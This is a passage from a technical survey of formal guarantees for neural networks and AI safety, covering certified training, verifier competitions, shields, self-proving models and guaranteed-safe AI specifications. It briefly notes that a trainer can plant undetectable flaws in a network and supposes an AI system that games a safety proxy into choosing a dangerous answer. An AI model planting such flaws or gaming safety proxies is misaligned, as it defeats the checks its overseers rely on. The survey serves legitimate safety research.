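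This result can help a company tell whether its specialised model has merely memorised the training questions. But it no longer holds if the questions change after release, unless the company collects labelled examples of the new ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that bounds that rely on compression apply to the compressed model and may not hold for the original.

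Zhu and colleagues note that their theorem does not restrict how training finds the network. This let them use a teacher and a student, but it also means that the bound gives no information about the individual training steps. A training run could repeatedly break and restore the same requirement without changing the bound.

### Constitutions and model specs

Developers of language models also write down in ordinary language how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. These documents cover situations that no training example includes, so they resemble specifications more than a data set does.

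The documents that set out a model's principles are much less precise than a specification of division. A document may require a model to be honest and kind without settling what it should do when someone asks for an opinion on a bad poem. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the choice between the principles then depends on the people who rate answers and on the training algorithm itself.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) shows that such cases are common enough to find systematically. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and gave them to twelve leading models. In the specifications, the researchers found contradictions between principles, ambiguous wording and too little detail to tell better answers from worse ones. The models violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in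 scenarios where they disagreed strongly.

Nobody can refine an impossible specification into code, but training produces a model even if its written principles cannot all be satisfied together. Developers therefore learn about a contradiction only if they look for it, as these researchers did.

Clearer principles would help, but they would not turn training into refinement. The requirement that f(1) stay within 0.1 of 1 is precise, and a single gradient step still broke it. Developers use their documents to choose examples and rate answers, and the ratings influence the loss. Nobody proves that an update keeps the model within the document, and developers can only check the result afterwards. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) treats developers' published safety claims as specifications and turns them into tests with many variations of each input. It warns that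 some claims cannot be observed from outside, and that a large benchmark may not cover all of a developer's claims.

### What would change the answer

Training would have steps like refinement if developers could prove that each update preserves a requirement for every relevant input, and if the model could still learn enough under this restriction. The closest existing method is in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025). Before further training, the method calculates a lower and an upper limit for each weight and proves that the requirement holds for any weights within these limits. If an update goes outside them, the method moves the weights back to the nearest permitted values.

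In the one-weight example, the limits are 0.9 and 1.1. The gradient step to 1.4 would stop at 1.1, so f(1) would be 1.1 and the requirement would still hold, but the loss would fall only to 1.625 instead of 0.8. Limiting the weights in this way works for any new data and any training algorithm. If there are several requirements, the weights must stay within all the limits at once, so earlier requirements still hold after later updates. The method therefore has both a proper order and a proof for each step.

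However, the requirement it preserves is an average, such as accuracy on an earlier task, and the guarantee is statistical because the developers estimate this average from a sample. The calculated limits on the outputs also become looser as networks get deeper, so the early layers of a deep network may hardly be able to change at all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small image network, on the last layer of a larger one, and on single layers that classify text using the fixed outputs of language models. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends it to systems that choose actions, where the requirement specifies which actions are unsafe in which situations, but it has the same problem with deep networks.

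The conclusion would have to change if someone made this work for every layer of a large language model, with a requirement that covers every input in a clearly defined set. A lower rate of forgetting or a tighter generalisation bound would not be enough, because both are averages.

Finding separable parts of a network could also help. If researchers could prove that certain weights never affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request, developers could train those weights freely without changing the refusals. The experiment that removed a model's broad misalignment by removing a few directions from its activity suggests that some behaviours may be easier to isolate than the number of weights implies. But that experiment measured answers to a limited set of questions and did not prove anything about answers to others.

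## Guarantees built in during training

Ordinary training provides no proof that the resulting network has any particular property. But developers can guarantee one chosen property by changing the training, the structure of the network or the system around it. This usually lowers accuracy, increases computing time or limits design choices.

### Bounds for one unit

A network should still classify a photo of a cat as a cat if every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Ordinary networks often fail to do this, and there are too many altered photos to test them all. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, limits on the network's output for a whole set of inputs. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, applies interval analysis from abstract interpretation to a network.

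For example, one unit might compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Its input x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

1. Doubling x₁ gives a number between 1.8 and 2.2.
2. Subtracting x₂ gives at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.
3. Both limits are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.

These limits are exact, but more layers make them looser. Suppose a second unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), which is between 0.6 and 1.4. The network subtracts the second unit from the first and outputs "cat" if the result is positive. For these inputs, the result is x₂, so the output is always "cat". But subtracting the intervals gives a range from 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 to 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, which does not rule out "dog". The lower limit combines the first unit's lowest value, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the second unit's highest, which needs x₁ =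 1.1. Each further layer can add more of these impossible combinations.

### Training on the worst case

Certified training puts these limits into the loss. With two classes, a common loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the right answer wins. If the unaltered photo has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the example network has three possible losses:

| Margin used in the loss | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|
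| For the unaltered photo | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| In the true worst case | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| In the worst case the intervals allow | −0.2 | 0.80 |

Ordinary training reduces the first loss, and certified training reduces the third. The third is never lower than the second, so reducing it also limits the true worst case. Certified training can do this partly by tightening the intervals. For example, a network with the single unit ReLU(x₂) gives the same outputs for these inputs, but its intervals are exact and its third loss is only 0.51. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, reported that networks do adapt to make the intervals tighter, although the intervals can be very loose for networks trained normally.

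Training a network to keep its intervals tight leaves it less freedom to fit the data, so it makes more mistakes on unaltered photos. The best recent methods therefore search for a harmful alteration of each training photo and train on a weighted average of the loss at that alteration and the loss from the intervals. This average can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it proves nothing by itself, and developers still have to run a slower verifier on the finished network. This kind of certified training makes after-the-fact verification easier, much as the decision to keep interrupts mostly off did for seL4.

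### What certified training achieves

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted alteration changes the answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared "teacher" networks, trained only against attacks, with "student" networks, whose training also used interval bounds. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photos. An alteration of 2/255 changes each colour value by at most two of its 255 steps.

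| Test images | Largest alteration | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | Student's ordinary accuracy | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The verifier could not certify the teachers on any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each, but the teachers may still be hard to fool. *LiST* (2026) points out that the true share of robust answers lies between the certified accuracy and the share that survives attacks. For the CIFAR-10 student with alterations of 2/255, these are 65.1% and 68.4%. Attacks on its teacher failed on 72.4% of the images, so the teacher may well be more robust than the student, although nobody can prove it.

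Progress on larger alterations has almost stopped. On CIFAR-10 with alterations of 8/255, a well-tuned version of the 2018 method has a certified accuracy of 35.3%, only half a percentage point below the new student. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that newer methods lose much of their apparent advantage once researchers tune the older ones properly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) confirmed this in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, where better tuning alone improved an existing method by about two percentage points on TinyImageNet. They also criticise the common practice of tuning methods on the same images used to measure final accuracy. Their results were always worse when they tuned on separate images, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

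A verifier can certify that no small alteration to a new photo changes the network's answer, but it can't prove that the answer is right. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger changes, such as snow on the lens.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

Other networks are designed so that a property holds whatever weights training finds. One such property is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the margin for a photo is 0.5 and can change by at most 1 for each unit of distance between photos, a single division, 0.5 by 1, shows that no alteration smaller than 0.5 can reverse the answer.

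No known algorithm quickly calculates the exact limit on how much a network can stretch distances for every network. Multiplying the limits of the layers is easy but can give far too high a number. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance give a limit of 1,024, even if no input makes all ten do so at once.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using layers that preserve or shrink distances. For instance, a layer that rotates a point preserves distances whatever the angle, so training can choose the angle freely. An ordinary gradient step would turn the rotation into something else. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the old rotation by a small rotation, so each update preserves the property, just as each pass through a loop preserves the loop's invariant. They approximate these updates to save time, and correct the accumulated errors once per pass through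 the training data.

Their largest network has two billion weights and was tested on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photos. Its ordinary accuracy was 57.0%, and its certified accuracy was 41.2% for alterations up to a distance of 36/255. This distance combines the changes to all the colour values, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 photo by 2/255 would give a distance of about 111/255, three times as large.

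### Networks whose output cannot fall

Sometimes an output should never fall when a certain input rises. A lender may require, for example, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. A developer can ensure this by storing a number v for each weight and using v² as the weight. Because v² is never negative, a higher income can only raise the values in each layer or leave them the same.

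With ReLU units, however, such a network can only represent functions that get steeper or stay equally steep, so it cannot represent a score that rises with income and then levels off. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that four layers are enough to approximate any function that never falls if ReLU alternates with its mirror image, which replaces positive numbers with 0.

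Developers can instead add a penalty to the loss whenever the output falls as the input rises, but this only discourages falls near the training data. Or they can train the network without this constraint and verify the property afterwards, an approach that *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces back to 2020. A guarantee built into the network's structure also holds far from the training data. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) shows that it holds even when noise in the data suggests that the output should fall. This is useful if the requirement is right, but more data cannot correct the network if it is wrong.

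The particle physics laboratory CERN uses networks with both kinds of guarantee. Its LHCb experiment records about 30 million beam crossings a second but can store only about 100,000 events a second, so software has to discard the rest permanently. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes small networks that help choose what to keep. A limit on their rate of change prevents small measurement errors from altering a score much. For four of the nine inputs of one network, including measures of momentum, a higher value can never lower the score. This helps keep unusual particles that the training data did not include. In simulations, the network kept more of the particles that travel unusually far than an unrestricted network of the same size did, and about as many of the others. The guarantees barely reduced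 performance here, probably because physicists already knew how these inputs should affect the score.

### Correcting the output

A projection layer is a final step that replaces a network's output with the nearest permitted one. Suppose two heaters share a supply of 10 kilowatts, and a network proposes 8 for one and 6 for the other. The nearest permitted pair is 6 and 4. The total never exceeds 10, whatever the network proposes. Developers can train the network with this layer in place. Finding the nearest point takes longer if the permitted set has a more complicated shape.

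The permitted actions often depend on what will happen next. In reinforcement learning, developers can use a shield, which blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state. For example, a cart approaches a wall d metres away. Each second, an agent raises its speed by 1 metre per second, lowers it by 1 or keeps it, and the cart then travels at the new speed for one second. If the new speed is s and the cart brakes from then on, it needs s + (s − 1) + … + 1 = s(s + 1)/2 metres to stop. So the shield allows a speed s only if

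s(s + 1)/2 ≤ d

At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 4, the agent may keep its speed because that requires exactly 10 metres. Speeding up to 5 would require 15 metres, so the shield overrides any attempt to do so.

The proof uses the invariant v(v − 1)/2 ≤ d, where v is the current speed. Under this invariant, slowing down to v − 1 is always allowed, so the agent always has a safe action. After a second at an allowed speed s, the remaining distance is at least s(s + 1)/2 − s = s(s − 1)/2, so the invariant still holds. If it holds at the start, the cart never hits the wall, even while the agent is still learning and acts at random. This guarantee requires no proof about the network, but it assumes that the brakes work as described, so it doesn't apply on wet rails.

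### Turning a policy into a program

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Developers can run a trained network in many situations, record its choices and fit a short program to them. They then verify the program and use it instead of the network. For the cart, the program might be:

```
if d > 20 and v < 5 then speed up
else slow down
```

Speeding up leads to a speed of at most 5, from which the cart needs 15 metres to stop, and it has more than 20. Slowing down is safe because of the invariant, so the program is safe. However, if the cart starts from rest and distances are whole metres, it always stops at least 6 metres short of the wall, and the network may have stopped much closer. The loss in performance is likely to be greater for a policy that works from camera images, since no short program is known that recognises a wall in a photo.

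In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) still use neural networks but divide the task into parts. Their simulated agent has to cross nine rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs its movements. When they trained a single policy for the whole route, it sometimes hit a wall, and their method could not verify it. So they trained separate policies to get from one room to another, each with a learned function V as its certificate. V is at most 1 where the agent starts and at least λ at the walls. Like the variant of a loop, V must fall with every step until the agent reaches its goal, but only on average. The chance of hitting a wall is then at most 1/λ.

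Combining three of these policies, much as the composition rule combines steps in a derivation, gave a route across the rooms with a guaranteed chance of success. That guarantee was only about 33%, the product of the individual guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, though the true chance may be much higher. The proof also requires an exact description of the agent's movement and the noise.

### Contracts for learned parts

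In contract-based design, engineers refine most of a system from its specification and treat the network as one part with stated limits. Its contract has an assumption and a guarantee, which correspond to a precondition and a postcondition. Suppose the cart uses a camera and a network to estimate its distance from the wall. The contract might assume daylight and a clean lens, and guarantee that the estimate e is never more than 2 metres too high. The shield can then use e − 2 in place of d, and slow the cart down unless it can confirm that another choice is safe. The proof still holds, but the cart has to brake earlier.

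A retrained network can replace the old one without a new proof of the whole system if its guarantees are at least as strong and hold under the same or weaker assumptions. This is also refinement, but between finished networks instead of training steps.

Engineers still have to show that the network meets its contract. They can't prove this for the camera without a formal description of every photo of a wall 10 metres away, so they have to rely on tests. If tests show that at most one estimate in 10,000 is too high by more than 2 metres, the chance of at least one such error in a journey with 1,000 estimates is at most 10%. The proof for the rest of the cart then covers at least 90% of journeys, if the tests resemble real use.

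### Is this correctness by construction?

Some of these methods can fairly be called correct by construction. The rotations preserve distances after every exact update, and squared weights are never negative, so we know the property holds without examining the finished network. The shield has an invariant and a proof, like any derived program. Certified training has a weaker claim to the name because its guarantees come from a verifier that runs after training.

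Each method secures one simple property, which doesn't cover whether the system does its job. A credit score that is the same for everyone never falls when income rises, and a cart that never moves never hits a wall. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters was limited in the same way, but it was still useful because it protected the operating system's memory.

Adding properties until they cover the whole purpose would not make the stronger claim true. Suppose a network has to divide 17 by 5, and a projection layer enforces the full specification of division. The layer permits only q = 3 and r = 2, so it has to do the division itself and the network contributes nothing. Developers use learning where they can't write such a specification, for example for recognising a cat. They can build in the part of the purpose that they can state, and need tests for the rest. For the cart, the part they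 can state prevents the worst accident. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, a limit on answer length would be easy to build in but would prevent very little harm.

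## Verifying trained networks and their outputs

Most neural networks have no guarantee built in, so any proof about one has to start from its trained weights, much as de Gouw and de Boer had to start from the finished code of TimSort. The proof may cover every input in some region, every future step of a machine that the network controls, or only a single answer.

### From a network to a constraint problem

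A trained network is a fixed formula, so a solver can search for an input that makes it misbehave. For example, take a network with two ReLU units. It computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for an input x between −1 and 1. The developer wants to prove that y is always below 1.5. As in deductive verification, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy the opposite:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(−x), y = u + v, y ≥ 1.5

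For a ReLU with input x and output u, either x ≥ 0 and u = x, or x ≤ 0 and u = 0. Once the solver has chosen one of these cases for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, and these are easy to solve. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Probably no method can quickly verify every ReLU network, because a ReLU network can encode any satisfiability problem. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when all three are 0, and 0 otherwise. A single unit can therefore test the condition "a or b or c", and a few more units can detect inputs other than 0 and 1. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would also quickly solve every satisfiability problem, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

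### Splitting and pruning

Many networks are easier than the worst case. Most leading verifiers use a method called branch and bound:

1. Calculate limits on the output for the whole input region, using bound propagation. If these prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If there is one, stop.
3. Split the problem into two cases, usually by the sign of one ReLU's input or by cutting the input region in half.
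4. Treat each case in the same way, and discard it as soon as its limits prove the property.

In the example, interval bounds put u and v each between 0 and 1, which only shows that y is at most 2. This doesn't prove that y < 1.5, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU. If x ≥ 0, then v is 0 and y is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then u is 0 and y is at most 1. Both bounds are below 1.5, so the verifier can discard both cases without splitting on the second ReLU.

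Tighter limits reduce the number of splits needed. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so a verifier that uses them proves y ≤ 1 without splitting. Unlike intervals, the lines reflect that both units depend on x.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

The first well-known success was with ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft about possible collisions. One version uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores each of five possible warnings. One property requires that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict.

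In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked such properties with Reluplex, a solver that first satisfies the linear constraints and allows the ReLU constraints to be violated. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits into cases only on ReLUs that need repeated repair. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, usually needed less than three seconds per problem. It proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

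### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks became larger and the properties more complex every year. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. This average hides large differences:

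| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

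For the photos and traffic signs, the property was that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. Some of VGG16's 18 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which may help explain why it looks like the greatest success. The CIFAR-100 and transformer problems exclude images that a simple method could already verify, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

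A wider network can be more accurate but harder to verify. Kaulen trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 to withstand alterations of up to 2/255, one wider than the other. The wider one classified 85.4% of unaltered photos correctly, compared with 83.5% for the narrower one. But α,β-CROWN failed to reach a result within 1,000 seconds for 14.3% of the wider network's test photos, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one, and the wider network's certified accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 66.0%.

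How a network represents a function also affects how hard the network is to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. In theory, developers could instead look for a similar network that they could verify even with interval analysis, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says the known way to construct one is likely to take exponential effort.

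Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The vision transformers are a closer comparison because language models are also transformers, but they have only two or three layers, and Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many weights. Even with transformers this small, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems unsolved.

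A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 of the transformer properties. However, the proposers had removed most images with counterexamples, so a false claim of proof might go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect, sometimes because the tool did not supply a valid counterexample. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The organisers hope to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool claims a property holds, which would remove the need to trust these large verifiers.

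### Certificates for controllers

A network that controls a machine acts repeatedly, and its errors can add up. Checking 1,000 steps directly would require a constraint problem with 1,000 copies of the network, but a verifier with a certificate needs to check only one step.

Suppose a drone is x metres above its intended height, where a negative x means it is below. Without control, x would grow by 20% every second. Each second, the controller changes the height by −0.7x, so x becomes 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. A Lyapunov function V is 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step. Here V(x) = |x| works, because it halves every second. So the drone keeps getting closer to its intended height, and if it starts within a metre of that height, it stays within a metre.

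The small network from the earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computes |x|. For more complicated machines, developers train V as a second network, and a verifier searches for a state in which V does not decrease. To prove that the drone avoids a region, they can instead use a function that never increases and is higher in that region than at the start.

Gusts of wind may make V rise occasionally even if it falls on average. The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues allow for such noise. Their V is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value. If V starts at 1 and is never negative, its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. If the chance were higher, stopping the process whenever V reached 100 would give V an average above 1, which is impossible for a supermartingale that starts at 1.

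The 2026 competition included Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). The whole network, including the controller and the drone's motion, has only 275 weights. The two leading tools solved all 80 problems, proving 68 properties and refuting 12, and no other tool proved any. The proposers had replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to the real drone only if both this network and the equations are accurate enough. Ladner and colleagues also report results for 12 safety certificates that had to hold in every state the machine could be in. Three tools solved all 12, and half the certificates turned out to be wrong.

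### Networks as proofs about chips

A learned certificate can also prove a property of a system that contains no neural network. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to computer chips in *Neural Model Checking*. Suppose a chip serves eight devices in turn and must eventually serve every device that makes a request. If a device waited forever, the number of turns left before the chip serves it would have to keep falling forever, which is impossible.

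For real chips, finding such a number is the hard part. The researchers train a network to find it:

1. Simulate the chip with random inputs and record its steps.
2. Train a network whose output never rises in these steps, and falls at every step that a violation would have to repeat forever. The loss has to reach exactly zero, because anything above zero means that a recorded step breaks the rule.
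3. Ask a solver whether any possible step breaks the rule. If one does, use it for further training. If none does, the chip meets its specification.

In a test on 194 problems, the method solved on average 60% more than the academic tool ABC, 34% more than nuXmv and 11% more than the leading commercial tool, for any time limit below five hours. Training doesn't prove anything, but this is harmless because the solver checks every possible step. So training can help find proofs even though it doesn't work like refinement.

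The chip was easier to verify than most AI systems because its designers had described its behaviour exactly. Dalrymple's gatekeeper plan also needed certificates, but for systems such as electricity grids, whose surroundings are much harder to describe.

### Models that prove single answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, ask for less than a proof about the whole network. They train a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier that this answer is correct. Their main example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 15 and 21, the model should answer 3 and add the numbers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 3 divides both 15 and 21, and that

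3·15 − 2·21 = 3

Suppose the model answers 3 and gives whole numbers s and t with 15s + 21t = 3. Any number that divides both 15 and 21 must also divide the left side, and therefore 3, so there is no larger common divisor. If the model answered 1, it would need 15s + 21t = 1, which is impossible because the left side is always a multiple of 3.

The verifier may also ask questions, which lets it check some claims that have no known short certificate. Suppose a guest claims that two colas taste different. Twenty times in a row, the host secretly pours one at random and asks the guest which it is. If the colas taste the same, the guest has about one chance in a million of getting every answer right. Such a verifier may accept a false claim, but only with a small, known probability.

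Training has the model either imitate recorded conversations that convinced the verifier or try its own and learn from those that the verifier accepts. Neither method guarantees that the model will succeed. The protection against wrong answers holds for every question and every model, even a malicious one, but the rate at which the model gives answers it can prove is only an average over some set of questions.

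If 98% of a model's answers pass on a test set, the user still has no answer for the other 2%, and the pass rate may be lower on different questions. A proof that 3 is the right divisor gives no information about the model's next answer or how it would respond to a request for medical advice. Nobody has written a verifier that can tell right medical advice from wrong.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

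A verifier usually treats a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Researchers who understood how the network works might be able to prove more with less computation, just as it helped Dijkstra to know that n was the number of portions in his buffer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, into proofs.

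Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input affects the output. In these models, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The model then copies the number that receives the most attention.

The researchers used this explanation to prove lower limits on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs:

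| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three internal paths separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the paths | 2^21 | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation further lowers the proved accuracy much more, because the explanation isn't exact. It leaves out small numbers that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. For example, 100 errors of up to 0.01 each may almost cancel out in practice, but a proof based only on their sizes has to allow for a total error of 1. One of the simpler ways of limiting these errors reduced the proved accuracy to about 0.0003%.

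Gross and colleagues warn that this problem grows as errors pass through more components, until the proof guarantees nothing. Their models have one layer with one attention head, while large language models have dozens of layers with many heads each. They chose lists of four numbers because trying every input was infeasible for longer lists. They tested their method on another 604 models with lists of other lengths. Applying it to a language model would require a far better explanation of the model and a precise statement of its task.

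*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for testing explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter limit. This may be the proofs' most practical use for now. In theory, whoever trains a network can plant flaws that no feasible inspection would find.

### Computation or a property worth proving

Engineers can state useful properties for a collision-warning network, and computation was the main obstacle to verifying them until verifiers improved. Computation is still the main obstacle for larger image classifiers. Engineers can easily specify that small changes to the image must not change the answer, but the verifier often runs out of time checking this.

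For language models, the first obstacle to verification is the lack of a property worth proving. The sentence classifiers from the competition show this on a small scale. They recognise, for instance, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot. The proposers reworded each example sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a point with 30 coordinates, and took the smallest box containing these points. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 such problems with a limit of 20 seconds each, so computation was no obstacle. But a user may word the question in a way that falls outside the box, and nearly all the points inside it correspond to no sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the coordinates.

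If developers had a verifier that could instantly prove any true property of a language model, they could prove that the model never prints a certain password, but a simple filter on its output can already guarantee this. The verifier would be more useful for a property such as "never help anyone build a bomb", but somebody would first have to define which answers count as help. Even with that definition, results for small transformers suggest that the computation required by a real verifier would be a large obstacle.

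## Can safety be specified and the world modelled?

Guaranteed-safe AI relies on a safety specification and, for most useful properties, a world model. For example, a developer who wants to prove that a chatbot never helps anyone build a bomb would need a definition of help and, usually, a model of what people will do with the chatbot's answers. The main dispute about this approach is whether anyone can write such specifications and models for the AI systems that worry people most.

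### Two scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. For the AI system that controls a reservoir's gate, the levels of world model might look like this:

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | A system trained on old weather records |
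| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts tomorrow's water level |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, which people test against models of their own | An AI model that proposes many accounts of rain and rivers, and gives those of hydrologists enough weight |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations that hydrologists have checked one by one |
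| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Equations for the water's flow, derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The program only ever sends the commands *open* and *close*" |

Level 5 gives the most safety but only covers properties that don't depend on the surroundings, so it can't ensure that the town stays dry. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but this may be impossible for an ecosystem or the world economy. An AI system would then have to learn or write the model. Developers can also mix levels, for example by using a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby.

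The scale for specifications runs from nothing to everything:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The verdicts of human judges |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI model interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part |
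| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for broad properties |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |

An AI grader that applies a developer's written constitution is at level 2. Engineers who design controllers routinely work at level 3. The dispute is mostly about whether level 3 is enough and whether anyone can get beyond it.

### A robot and a chatbot

Collision avoidance is a level 3 property. For a warehouse robot, the specification might require that, at every moment, either the robot is standing still or every person is at least 1 metre away. If it required only the distance, someone could violate it by walking up to a parked robot.

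The world model for this robot can let people move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, so it doesn't need to predict where they will go. Suppose the robot needs one second to stop and travels at most 1 metre in that time. A person can come 3 metres closer during that second, so the robot has to start braking when anyone is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 metres away. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a model nondeterministic. It contains a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification for all of them.

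They contrast such cases with a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache. The usual dose is safe for most adults, but it could hurt someone who has already taken a cold remedy containing the same drug. A rule about the text alone can't distinguish the two cases. The world model would have to include the user's body and what the user had already taken.

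Making the world model nondeterministic doesn't help much here. If, under the model, users might do anything with an answer, including swallowing a whole packet of pills, then hardly any useful answer counts as safe.

The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is hard if nobody understands how the network works. Even someone who knew all the consequences of an answer might not know whether to call it harmful. For example, a user who leaves a marriage on the chatbot's advice may be grateful while the spouse is devastated.

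### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers can replace harm with a proxy, such as user complaints, that is easier to measure and usually accompanies harm. But once an AI system optimizes for the proxy, the proxy can stop being a reliable measure of harm. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who introduced it in 1975.

A safety proxy that is accurate enough for a weak system can be useless for a strong one. Suppose a proxy scores the safety of 1,000 possible answers and gets all but one right, mistakenly giving its highest score to a dangerous answer. A system that chooses at random picks that answer once in a thousand times, while a system that looks for the highest score picks it every time.

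Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure by requiring a specification that the system can satisfy completely. If a score of 90 out of 100 is enough, the system gains nothing by searching for the highest score. This works only if the system has no other reason to choose a dangerous answer. A system that also tries to keep users talking, for instance, will choose a dangerous answer if it passes the safety test and is the most engaging.

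Their other answers are ways of making do without a full definition of harm.

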